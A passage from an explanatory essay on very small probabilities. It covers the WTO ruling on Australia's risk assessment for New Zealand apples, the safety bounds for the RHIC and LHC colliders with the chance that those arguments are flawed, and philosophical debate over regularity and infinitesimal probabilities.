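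None of these distributions is a neutral description of ignorance. A log-uniform distribution cannot start at zero, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, so the analyst has to choose a minimum above zero. Powell points out that as this minimum approaches zero, the distribution turns into a spike at zero. The average falls slowly, however, and lowering the minimum by a factor of ten million, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁶, divides the average by only 3.3.

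The maximum has much more influence. Even in the widest log-uniform distribution, 90 per cent of the average comes from values above one in ten million. If the maximum were one in 100 million instead of one in a million, the uniform distribution would give one event every four years instead of 25 a year.

### Would another distribution have changed the decision?

Only 3.9 per cent of the apples arrive infested, so the 25 events would result in about one exposure a year if every infested apple ended up near a susceptible plant. Most would not, which is how the agency's final estimate could be between one in a thousand and one in twenty per year.

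That estimate is roughly proportional to the average exposure value. Sgrillo's triangular distribution would have reduced it by a third, enough to bring it below the threshold of 0.001 only if it had started below 0.0015. The log-uniform distribution from 10⁻⁹ would have brought it below the threshold if it had started below about 0.0035, and the one from 10⁻¹⁶ if it had started below about 0.0115. An estimate near the top of the "very low" range would have stayed above the threshold with all three distributions. But reducing the maximum exposure value to one in 100 million would have divided the estimate by a hundred and removed the need for measures anywhere in that range.

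The agency also used the same range for the chance that clean apples would become contaminated in transport, where it hardly mattered. Its average of one in two million adds about 25 infested apples to nearly two million that are already infested. By contrast, every possible infection depends on exposure, so halving the exposure value halves the final estimate.

Using a triangular distribution does not solve the problem by itself. The agency used one for the contamination step but put its peak at one in two million, the middle of the range, so its average was the same as that of the uniform distribution.

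### The ruling and Australia's defence

The panel found that the uniform distribution, combined with a maximum that Australia had not adequately justified, "would tend to overestimate the likelihood of such 'negligible' events" (paragraph 7.496, quoted by Powell). The panel relied partly on Sgrillo, who said that a probability is a hypothesis about a real process and should be based on sampling. Bernardo Latorre, an expert on European canker, called the range one of the main weaknesses of the analysis. The panel also cited the dictionary definition of "negligible" as something small enough to ignore.

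The maximum had a precedent. In an earlier dispute over Japan's restrictions on American apples, the Australian plant-disease expert Chris Hayward told a WTO panel that the standard scientific meaning of "negligible" was a likelihood between zero and one in a million, and the panel noted his definition in its 2003 report. But the experts in the Australian case said the term had no standard definition.

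Australia defended the uniform distribution as the right choice when there is too little information to identify a most likely value. Gritta Schrader, the panel's other risk-assessment specialist, had said it was useful in that situation. Australia argued that the panel should have asked only whether the agency's choice was within the range that scientists would consider legitimate, not whether another was better. It also argued that the panel had failed to check whether each fault made a material difference, citing contamination in transport as one that did not.

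Schrader's point supports a distribution with no peak, but not the particular range from zero to one in a million. An analyst who does not know whether a probability is nearer one in a million or one in a billion still has to decide how much weight to give each, and a uniform distribution gives nearly all the weight to the higher values. But the triangular distribution with its peak at zero assumes that zero is the most likely value, which the evidence may not show either.

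The WTO's Appellate Body rejected Australia's proposed test. It held that a panel should accept scientific evidence from a respected source even if most scientists disagree with it, but must also check whether a government's conclusions follow from that evidence. The same check applies when officials fill gaps with expert judgement, and the officials must explain how they reached their numbers. If evidence is too scarce for a proper assessment, a government may be able to adopt provisional measures under another article of the agreement. The Appellate Body thought that Australia's decision to quantify the risks suggested some confidence in its evidence.

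They also accepted that the panel had considered the faults together. The panel had found that the estimates for four of the eight import steps were unsupported, as was much of the analysis of what would happen after the apples arrived. The ruling therefore did not depend only on the meaning of "negligible", and it did not establish a correct maximum or distribution for future cases.

WTO members adopted both reports on 17 December 2010, and Australia had until 17 August 2011 to comply, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Australia then ended the ban, as Lewis (2011) reported in *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years*. Australia had permitted imports in 2007, but no trade followed because the two countries never agreed on the required operating procedures.

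### Per apple, per shipment or per year

The panel's experts said that the meaning of "negligible" depends on whether the probability refers to one fruit, a whole population or a route of exposure over some period. The table shows how much this matters for 50 million apples a year, if they arrive in shipments of 100,000.

| One in a million per... | Events expected | Equivalent probability per apple |
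|---|---|---|
| Apple | 50 a year | 1 in a million |
| Shipment | 1 in 2,000 years | 1 in 100 billion |
| Year | 1 in a million years | 1 in 50 trillion |

According to the WTO report, Biosecurity Australia used the same scale to express the likelihood of exposure for a single apple and, later, to put the annual probability for all the apples into words. An event that was "negligible" for one apple could contribute to an annual risk that required protective measures, because a small risk repeated 50 million times can be serious. But a maximum of one in a million per year would be 50 million times stricter than the same figure per apple, so a justification for one cannot be used for the other. A floor has a definite effect only once the analyst has specified what it applies to, as is also true when a catastrophe is divided into several kinds.

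Because the floor applied to each apple, its effect also grew with the volume of trade. Doubling the number of apples doubles the expected number of events, even without any new evidence about the disease. According to the Third World Network, New Zealand complained that the agency had overestimated the volume of trade.

The unit also determines what evidence is needed. By the rule of three, it takes about three million clean samples to show with 95 per cent confidence that a probability is below one in a million. For exposure, each clean sample would be an infested apple left near a susceptible plant without passing on the bacteria. The conditions for the midge required inspectors to examine 3,000 apples from each lot, and a clean sample of that size shows only that fewer than about one in a thousand are infested.

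An import record would test the whole chain instead of one step. A year in which 50 million apples caused no outbreak would give an upper bound of about one outbreak per 17 million apples, which is still compatible with an average of up to three outbreaks a year at that volume. Showing from such a record alone that the annual probability was below one in a thousand, Australia's threshold for fire blight, would take about 3,000 years without an outbreak.

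## Particle colliders: the chance that the safety argument is wrong

When people feared that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth, physicists had to argue from theory and astronomy that it would not. They had no long record of similar events, as there could be for apple imports, that would eventually expose a bad estimate of the risk. The risks they calculated were so small that a mistake in the argument seemed more likely than the catastrophe. Some critics concluded that the chance of a mistake should limit how low anyone puts the probability of catastrophe.

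### Strangelets, black holes and unstable space

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, collides gold nuclei head-on at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) traces much of the alarm about RHIC to an attempt by the physicist Frank Wilczek to reassure people. Replying to a letter in *Scientific American* in 1999, Wilczek wrote that RHIC could not credibly produce black holes but might produce strangelets, lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the media took up the question.

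Wilczek was also one of the four physicists who reviewed the dangers in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, first issued in 1999). They considered three possible catastrophes. The first was that a black hole might swallow the Earth, but they calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would reach at most 10⁻²² of the strength needed to form one. The second was that, if the present state of empty space is not the most stable one, a collision might create a bubble of the more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The third was that a negatively charged strangelet might attract atomic nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the planet.

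A strangelet catastrophe could happen only if this kind of matter were stable, small lumps of it lasted long enough, those lumps had a negative charge, and the collider could make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely. One of their estimates put the chance of making a typical dangerous strangelet at 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's planned ten years. They multiplied together a factor of 0.02 for each extra particle in the strangelet and a factor of 0.2 for each of its 22 strange quarks. Data from an earlier accelerator suggested that the second factor might be as low as 0.03, which would make the result 10¹⁸ times smaller. As with chains of operator errors, multiplication produced a tiny number that depended entirely on the model.

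### Collisions that have already happened

The reviewers also had evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei. If *N* natural collisions have caused no catastrophe, the chance per collision is probably not much above 1/*N*. A collider that makes *n* similar collisions then has a risk of at most about *n*/*N*.

About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei have occurred close enough to the Earth, and long enough ago, for their effects to have reached it by now. RHIC was to make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the bound on the danger to empty space is 2 × 10⁻³⁶. For gold nuclei, which are much rarer in space, it is 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

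The Moon's surface has had about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei, so the same method gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for strangelets. But a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is almost at rest, so any strangelet it makes will fly off at high speed and probably break up. A head-on collision between two collider beams might leave a strangelet almost motionless and intact. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) lists the bounds that follow from the review's different assumptions. They range from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ over ten years, and the highest applies if only collisions at RHIC's full energy can make strangelets.

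*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) avoided the problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would collect in the gas that forms stars, and a star that contained one might explode like a supernova. Let *p* be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. The paper calculates that a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶*p* strangelets on average, so a galaxy of 25 billion stars would lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶*p* stars a year. A galaxy has only about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if there were 50 per cent more. This puts *p* below 10⁻¹⁹ and the annual risk from RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁹.

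This bound also depends on assumptions about strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues noted that a strangelet lasting slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second could do harm at RHIC but would decay before reaching a star. They considered such possibilities far-fetched and based their case mainly on theory.

### How small is small enough?

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that their bound does not show this. If the risk were as high as the bound allows, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years would be one. Over ten years the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁸, which allows up to 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion people. The weakest of the Moon bounds, one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths.

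The first version of the review by Jaffe and colleagues described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the claim after Kent criticised it, and he later guessed at their reasoning. If a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets would have formed on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of survival would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so its survival seems overwhelming evidence of safety. But if the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon's chance of survival would be e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. By the rule of three, a bound with 95 per cent confidence would be about three in 10,000.

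Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova bound, called it "absurd" to multiply such a bound by the world's population. A bound is not an estimate, and Kent accepted that the real risk might be zero. But he argued that anyone who relies on the bound alone must be willing to accept a risk of that size. He thought RHIC would never have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad.

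He also compared several possible limits.

| Basis | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| Arthur Compton's reported limit for the first atomic bomb tests | 3 in a million |
| Risk of extinction from an asteroid | about 10⁻⁹ a year |
| Less than one expected death | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| UK limits for nuclear waste, scaled up to the world's population | 10⁻¹⁵ a year |
| The same, counting future generations | 10⁻²² a year |

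Compton was a leading physicist in the American bomb project, where scientists had considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He reportedly said that the calculated risk was slightly below his limit, but Kent found nothing in the surviving analysis that could be used to derive a probability. Kent rejected the asteroid comparison because an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. Kent's two strictest limits can themselves be criticized for ignoring the benefits of an experiment.

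### What survivors can learn

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a gap in the evidence from cosmic rays. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would be no surprise even if catastrophes that destroy planets were common. The gap matters most for vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space. Its effects would travel at the speed of light, so they would destroy any observers as soon as the light from the event reached them.

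They tried to close the gap with the Earth's age. If catastrophes were frequent, they argued, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which they took to show, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that natural catastrophes occur at most about once in a billion years. From the Brookhaven review, they inferred that nature triggers such events at least a thousand times as often as a collider would. This gave an upper bound of 10⁻¹² a year for colliders.

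In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the risk if catastrophes destroy only planets that already exist. A planet's chance of lasting 4.6 billion years is then the same whenever it formed. This objection is strong for strangelets and black holes but weaker for a change in empty space, which would also prevent planets from forming later. Tegmark and Bostrom also had other evidence that strangelet catastrophes are rare, such as the survival of the other planets and of very old stars. Kent also argued that, on cautious assumptions, the factor of a thousand might be only ten, which would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰.

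### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, was designed for higher energies, and public concern moved to black holes. By then, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory had undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's claim that colliders could not make black holes. Most physicists who considered black holes at the LHC assumed that any produced would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but that process was an untested prediction.

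CERN issued a safety report in 2003, and *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) confirmed its conclusions. The review also considered black holes that do not evaporate. It concluded that the survival of stars and other bodies rules out the dangerous ones, and that any others would grow too slowly to matter within the lifetime of the solar system.

Ord and colleagues describe a 2008 analysis by the physicists Giddings and Mangano, which has three layers. First, several theories imply that black holes would evaporate quickly. Second, if they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. Third, if they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers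 can still see.

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster. But Mangano spoke of one below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

### Adding the chance of a mistake

Ord and colleagues applied their equation for flawed arguments to the Large Hadron Collider. In this equation, the total risk is the reported risk times the chance that the argument is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

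Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported risk. Replacing one in a billion with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would lower the total by only 1 per cent.

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues started with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. Under one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws may be higher, although physics may be less prone to error than medicine. They also considered how errors accumulate in long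 calculations. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, and if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent.

"Probing the Improbable" divides possible flaws in a safety argument into those in the theory, the model and the calculation, and gives historical examples of each. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test omitted the contribution of lithium-7 from their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

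These examples show that experts make serious mistakes even when much is at stake, but they don't show how often. Ord and colleagues chose them because they were failures, and a fair estimate of the error rate would also have to count the arguments that were correct. In addition, the Castle Bravo yield was only two to four times the prediction, and an error of that size in a collider bound of 10⁻³⁶ would make no practical difference.

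### The risk if the argument fails

The least certain number in the equation is the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The table holds the reported risk at one in a billion, the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, and the population at 6.5 billion.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 660 |
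| 1 in a million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.5 |

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable number of expected deaths. If society would accept 1,000 and the chance that the safety argument is flawed is one in 10,000, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low value without an argument for it, and called for further study by a group that included experts from outside physics.

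A defender of the collider can answer that a flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues wrote of their own bounds that the assumptions that would make the Moon's survival irrelevant would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. If the argument fails, the risk estimate returns to what a reasonable person would have believed without it. For strangelets, that person would still have theoretical reasons to doubt all four conditions. The value may therefore be far below 0.15 per cent, but it remains a judgement.

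The risk given a flaw also depends on what counts as a flaw. Kent misstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two, an error that he corrected in 2015 and that did not affect his conclusion. Counting every mistake of this kind raises the chance of a flaw but lowers the risk given one, because most are harmless. An analyst who combines an error rate that includes trivial mistakes with a risk that applies only to fundamental ones will overestimate the total risk.

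Another objection is that uncertainty about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true of ordinary probabilities. But a reported risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, and almost any other value would be higher.

### Several arguments at once

A second argument reduces the chance that every argument for safety is flawed. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk is still one in 10,000 when both are flawed, the risk added by possible flaws falls from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰, below the reported risk of one in a billion (10⁻⁹). Giddings and Mangano's analysis layers its arguments in this way.

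As with operator errors, a shared cause of failure can remove much of the benefit of having a second argument. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a mistake in basic physics invalidates both arguments, the added term is about 10⁻⁸, a hundred times higher than if the arguments were independent. Kent warned against simply combining the theoretical case for RHIC's safety with the evidence from cosmic rays, because the bounds from cosmic rays also rely on theory.

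### Prime numbers, lotteries and pencils

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument less formally in *Infinite Certainty*, where he treats confidence as an error rate. Someone who is 99.99 per cent sure of a statement is claiming that they could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He thought this might be possible for "2 + 2 = 4" but not for "53 is a prime number". Being 99.9999 per cent sure would require a million such statements, which would take about a year to say at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. Lindley exempted questions that logic can settle from Cromwell's rule, but Yudkowsky applies his test to arithmetic too, because a person can misremember or miscalculate.

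Scott Alexander's 2010 essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. This is the confidence inside the argument, and the confidence outside it must also allow for the model being wrong. If the incumbent lost, a bad model would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion event. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is useless, and the incumbent would have a 50% chance of losing in that case, the overall chance of losing is about one in 2,000.

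Probabilities below one in a million can be justified, as lotteries show. Someone who says of each ticket in a ten-million-ticket draw that it will lose will be wrong only once. That person may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of misunderstanding the rules, but this gives no reason to expect one particular ticket to win, so its chance stays near one in ten million. In the election, a useless model leaves each candidate with a substantial chance, so the same error rate produces a much higher floor than it does for a lottery ticket.

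The same problem arises with absurd claims. If every argument for safety left at least a one-in-10-million chance of catastrophe, dropping a pencil would carry that risk too, and we would expect about one in every ten million dropped pencils to end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous and the expected losses cancel. Such losses cancel whenever an equal residual term applies to every option, but they do not cancel for a collider if the danger comes only from switching it on.

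The reply depends on telling plausible mechanisms from implausible ones, and that judgement can also be wrong. If the stakes are large enough, an error that even slightly favours acting or not acting could matter, which is the difficulty behind Pascal's mugging.

### A floor that varies with the argument

The equation therefore justifies adding a residual term to the risk estimate, equal to the chance that the argument is flawed times the risk if it is. The size of this term depends on the argument. It is larger for a long, unchecked calculation about a danger with a credible mechanism than for a short calculation that several groups have confirmed. Like the allowance for completeness uncertainty in nuclear risk models, the term covers causes the analyst left out, but it also covers mistakes about the causes the analyst considered.

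Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may also be flawed. They consider a case in which there is a 90 per cent chance that people should take safety reports at face value. If a report gives a risk of one in a billion and their method gives one in a million, the weighted average is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The residual depends on the quality of the argument, so further work can reduce it. Ord and colleagues suggest that independent groups repeat the calculations, and that one team try to demonstrate a danger while another assesses it as objectively as possible. If a model also predicts smaller and more common accidents, analysts can compare those predictions with experience. Ord and colleagues think such methods could often lower the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

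Even so, showing that a collider meets the strictest limits would be very hard. If the safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, meeting Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year would require the annual risk given a flaw to be below 10⁻¹². With a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw, that risk would still have to be below 10⁻⁹. Several years of safe operation would not show that the risk is this low, because a collider with an annual risk of one in 10 million would almost certainly run for years without incident too.

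## An endless run of heads: whether every possible outcome can have a positive probability

An analyst can always add a small number to the probability of a single outcome, such as the catastrophe considered in a collider safety report. Regularity is the more general thesis that every possible outcome should have a probability above zero. In practice this is close to Cromwell's rule, but it raises problems when there are infinitely many outcomes.

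Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. The probability of heads on all of the first *n* tosses is 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in a million for 20 tosses and one in a billion for 30. An endless run of heads includes all of these shorter runs, so it cannot be more probable than any of them. Any fixed positive probability is therefore too high. Yet the run seems possible, because every endless sequence of heads and tails is equally improbable and one of them has to occur.

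### The case for regularity

In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran (2014) reconstructs and rejects four arguments for the thesis. One is about betting, and John Kemeny and Abner Shimony gave versions of it in 1955, as did the philosopher Brian Skyrms in 1980. It involves a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads forever. For someone who gives that outcome a probability of zero, the ticket's expected value is $0, so giving it away should seem fair. But whoever gives it away might have to pay a dollar and cannot gain anything.

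Two of the arguments are about learning, and the philosopher David Lewis made both in 1980. The first is the reason behind Cromwell's rule, that a person who starts at zero "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions" whatever the evidence. The second is about evidence that itself had a probability of zero. The usual definition of the probability of *A* given *B* is

p(*A* given *B*) = p(*A* and *B*) / p(*B*).

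If p(*B*) is zero, the formula for conditional probability, p(*A* and *B*)/p(*B*), becomes zero divided by zero, so it gives someone who learns *B* no new probability for anything. Hájek's *Staying Regular* gives the example of an infinitely sharp dart that lands at random on a line from 0 to 1. Given that the dart lands on ½, the probability that it lands on ½ is obviously 1, but the formula can't produce that answer because each point has a probability of zero.

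The last argument is that only impossible outcomes should have a probability of zero. If an endless run of heads has a probability of zero, it has the same probability as a contradiction, such as a toss that lands heads and does not land heads. Most people would think the run is at least slightly more likely.

Regularity also depends on what counts as possible. Hájek points out that pure logic does not rule out "Clinton is the number 17", although a rational person may give it a probability of zero. He thinks the most plausible version of regularity leaves out anything the person is certain is false, and he argues that even this version fails.

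### Williamson's second coin

Lewis and Skyrms knew that real numbers could not give the endless run a positive probability, so they proposed using infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson had constructed number systems, the hyperreals, that contain infinitesimals and obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. For example, half of an infinitesimal is a smaller infinitesimal, and an infinitesimal minus itself is zero.

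Williamson (2007), in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads*, argued that infinitesimals do not help. Let *x* be the probability that a fair coin lands heads on every toss from the first onwards, and *y* the probability that it lands heads on every toss from the second onwards. The longer run needs heads on the first toss as well, and the tosses are independent, so

*x* = ½*y*.

Now add a second fair coin, exactly like the first, which someone starts tossing at the moment of the first coin's second toss. Let *z* be the probability that it always lands heads. It should not matter when a person starts tossing a coin, so *z* = *x*. The second coin's tosses also take place at the same moments as the first coin's tosses from the second onwards, and the coins are alike, so *z* = *y*. It follows that *x* = *y*, and therefore

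*x* = ½*x*.

The only solution is zero. Since infinitesimals obey the same arithmetic, no infinitesimal satisfies the equation either.

### Are the two runs alike?

Defenders of regularity have to reject one of the two equalities involving the second coin. In 2008, Ruth Weintraub rejected *z* = *x*, arguing that the first coin's full run takes up every moment of the second coin's run and one more, which could make it less probable (Parker, 2021, *Weintraub's Response to Williamson's Coin Flip Argument*).

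This reply implies that if *z* is twice *x*, a coin that someone starts tossing one second later is twice as likely to land heads forever, and one started ten seconds later is 1,024 times as likely, even though the coins and the method of tossing are the same. Parker objects that a difference in timing is not a difference in the physical process, and that similar examples exist in which the two events share no times or places.

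Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, returned to an objection he first made in 2017, that the events differ in structure. Only one complete sequence of tosses has heads from the first toss onwards. Two sequences have heads from the second toss onwards, because the first toss can be heads or tails. That is a good reason for *y* to be twice *x*, which Williamson already accepts in his first step, but it helps less with the second coin. If each outcome describes both coins, all three events contain infinitely many outcomes, so counting them does not show which event is more probable.

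Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (*Infinitesimal Probabilities*, 2018) defend a full theory of infinitesimal probability against Williamson's argument and several others. Such a theory can be consistent, but it must give up some of the symmetries that made the coins look equally likely to land heads forever. Easwaran instead gives all three events a probability of zero.

### Finite, countable and uncountable lists

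The number of possible outcomes determines which kinds of floor a risk assessment system can use. If there are finitely many, the system can apply the same floor *f* to every outcome, as long as there are no more than 1/*f* outcomes.

No uniform floor works for a countably infinite list of outcomes, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, uses the example of a fair lottery in which any whole number could win. If every number had the same positive probability, some finite group of them would total more than 1. But a floor can shrink along the list. An analyst who sets aside 1 per cent of the total probability for remote outcomes could give the *n*th outcome a minimum of 0.01/2ⁿ, or 0.01/(*n*(*n* + 1)), which shrinks more slowly. Both sets of minimums add up to exactly 1 per cent.

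| Position in the list | Floor that halves each time | Slower floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 10th | 1 in 102,400 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 20th | 1 in 105 million | 1 in 42,000 |
| 100th | 1 in 10³² | 1 in 1 million |

Under either formula, evidence can change the probability of any outcome, but the two give very different expected losses. If the 20th outcome would cause a loss of a billion units, its expected loss is about 10 units under the first floor and 24,000 under the second. Moving the outcome to another place in the list also changes its expected loss, so the order of the list needs a justification. Priors over computer programs, which give longer programs less weight, have the same form.

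Some sets of outcomes, such as the points on a line or the endless sequences of heads and tails, are uncountable, which means that no numbered list can include them all. At most two outcomes can have a probability of ½ or more, at most three can have ⅓ or more, and so on. Every positive probability is at least 1/*n* for some whole number *n*, so listing these groups in turn would eventually reach every outcome with a positive probability. An uncountable set must therefore contain outcomes that are not on this list, all of which have a probability of zero.

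The endless run of heads could still have a positive probability. If an observer gives a one-in-a-million chance that the coin has two heads, the run has a probability of at least one in a million. Its probability is zero only for someone certain that the coin is fair. Doubts about the model can give particular sequences a positive probability in this way, but only a countable number of them.

Real systems can usually avoid the problem. A gauge that shows three digits has at most a thousand readings, and each can have a floor. For a forecast over a continuous range, a minimum density, like the one Metaculus adds to numerical forecasts, gives every interval a positive probability, although each exact value still has probability zero. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, notes that endless coin tosses do not come up in scientific practice.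 He argues that for the cases that do come up, it is enough to choose an ordinary probability measure that gives a positive probability to the possibilities that need one.

Greco has a different objection, which applies even when the number of outcomes is finite. A person or machine with limited computing power cannot assign a probability to every coherent hypothesis, including the hypothesis that it is a brain in a vat, and keep them all up to date. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method for it. Greco suggests that a reasoner first picks a small set of possibilities that matter for the decision, then assigns probabilities only to those. Being open-minded then depends mostly on choosing the set well. A probability floor has no effect on an outcome the analyst left out, unless the set includes a catch-all entry.

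### Why infinitesimals make poor floors

Infinitesimals do not remove the counting problem in general. In *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, Pruss (2012) proves that if the set of possibilities is large enough, they cannot all have positive probability, even with infinitesimals. Suppose the outcomes are put in order and added to a set one at a time. If each has a positive probability, each addition raises the probability of the set, so there must be at least as many different probabilities as outcomes. Any given number system has too few values for a large enough set of outcomes. Hájek calls this "a kind of arms race", in which defenders of regularity enrich the number system, critics enlarge the set of outcomes, and the critics can always win.

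Easwaran adds that nothing about a person could determine which infinitesimal they assign. He assumes that a person's degrees of belief depend on physical facts, and that real numbers can describe those facts completely. But the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove that any rule leads from real numbers to infinitesimal hyperreals unless the axiom of choice is added. He thinks it implausible that the link between brains and beliefs is that complicated. A defender of infinitesimals could reject his assumptions about physics or the mind, but Easwaran replies that a principle about probability is a poor reason to do so.

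Two practical problems also make an infinitesimal a worse floor than one in a billion. First, an infinitesimal prior is almost as hard to raise as a prior of zero. If the odds that the drunk man can predict coin tosses start out infinitesimal, they are still infinitesimal after a million correct guesses, because doubling an infinitesimal any finite number of times gives another infinitesimal. Easwaran shows that only evidence that was itself infinitesimally probable can make such a hypothesis likely. Second, multiplying an infinitesimal by any finite loss gives an infinitesimal expected loss, which would never justify spending even a cent on protection.

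### Starting from conditional probability

Another option is to accept that some possible outcomes have a probability of zero and to represent the difference between them in another way. In the systems of Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, the probability of *A* given *B* is a basic quantity instead of a ratio. It only has to satisfy

p(*A* given *B*) × p(*B*) = p(*A* and *B*).

When p(*B*) is zero, both sides of the equation are zero for any conditional probability from 0 to 1. In Williamson's example, the first coin's full run of heads and its run from the second toss onwards can both have a probability of zero, while the full run has a probability of ½ given the later run. Someone who somehow learned that all the later tosses were heads would still have a sensible probability for the first one.

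In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek argues for this approach on the ground that the ratio formula always leaves trouble spots. Every probability assignment gives uncountably many possibilities a value that is zero, infinitesimal or vague, or gives them no value at all.

This also answers the argument that a probability of zero should mean impossible. Given that either the endless run or a contradiction is true, the run has a probability of 1, so it can rank above the contradiction even though both have an unconditional probability of zero. Easwaran offers a second way to rank them, which treats one event as more likely than another if it includes all of the other's outcomes and at least one more.

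His reply to the betting argument is similar. If the ticket has an expected value of exactly zero, keeping it and giving it away have the same expected value. But giving it away could bring a loss and could never bring a gain, which can break the tie, so a sensible person keeps the ticket. Hájek illustrates this with a free offer of a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on ½. The offer has an expected value of zero, the same as nothing, but he thinks it is plainly better than nothing and concludes that expected value theory needs revision.

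Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, accepts that these substitutes rank possible events above impossible ones but gives a counterexample in which they rank other events wrongly. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular*, uses a lottery over the whole numbers to show that four plausible claims about rational confidence cannot all be true. Two of the claims are that degrees of belief are real numbers and that comparisons of confidence depend only on those numbers and on which events include which. Giving up regularity therefore does not by itself produce a satisfactory account of how people should compare very unlikely events.

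### Layers of probability

A third approach ranks probabilities in layers. Kemeny described an early version in 1955, and in 1991 the economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed a theory of decisions based on layers. The first layer is an ordinary set of probabilities, and outcomes with zero probability there can have a positive probability in a later layer. A decision-maker compares two actions by their expected value in the first layer, and looks at the second only if they tie exactly in the first.

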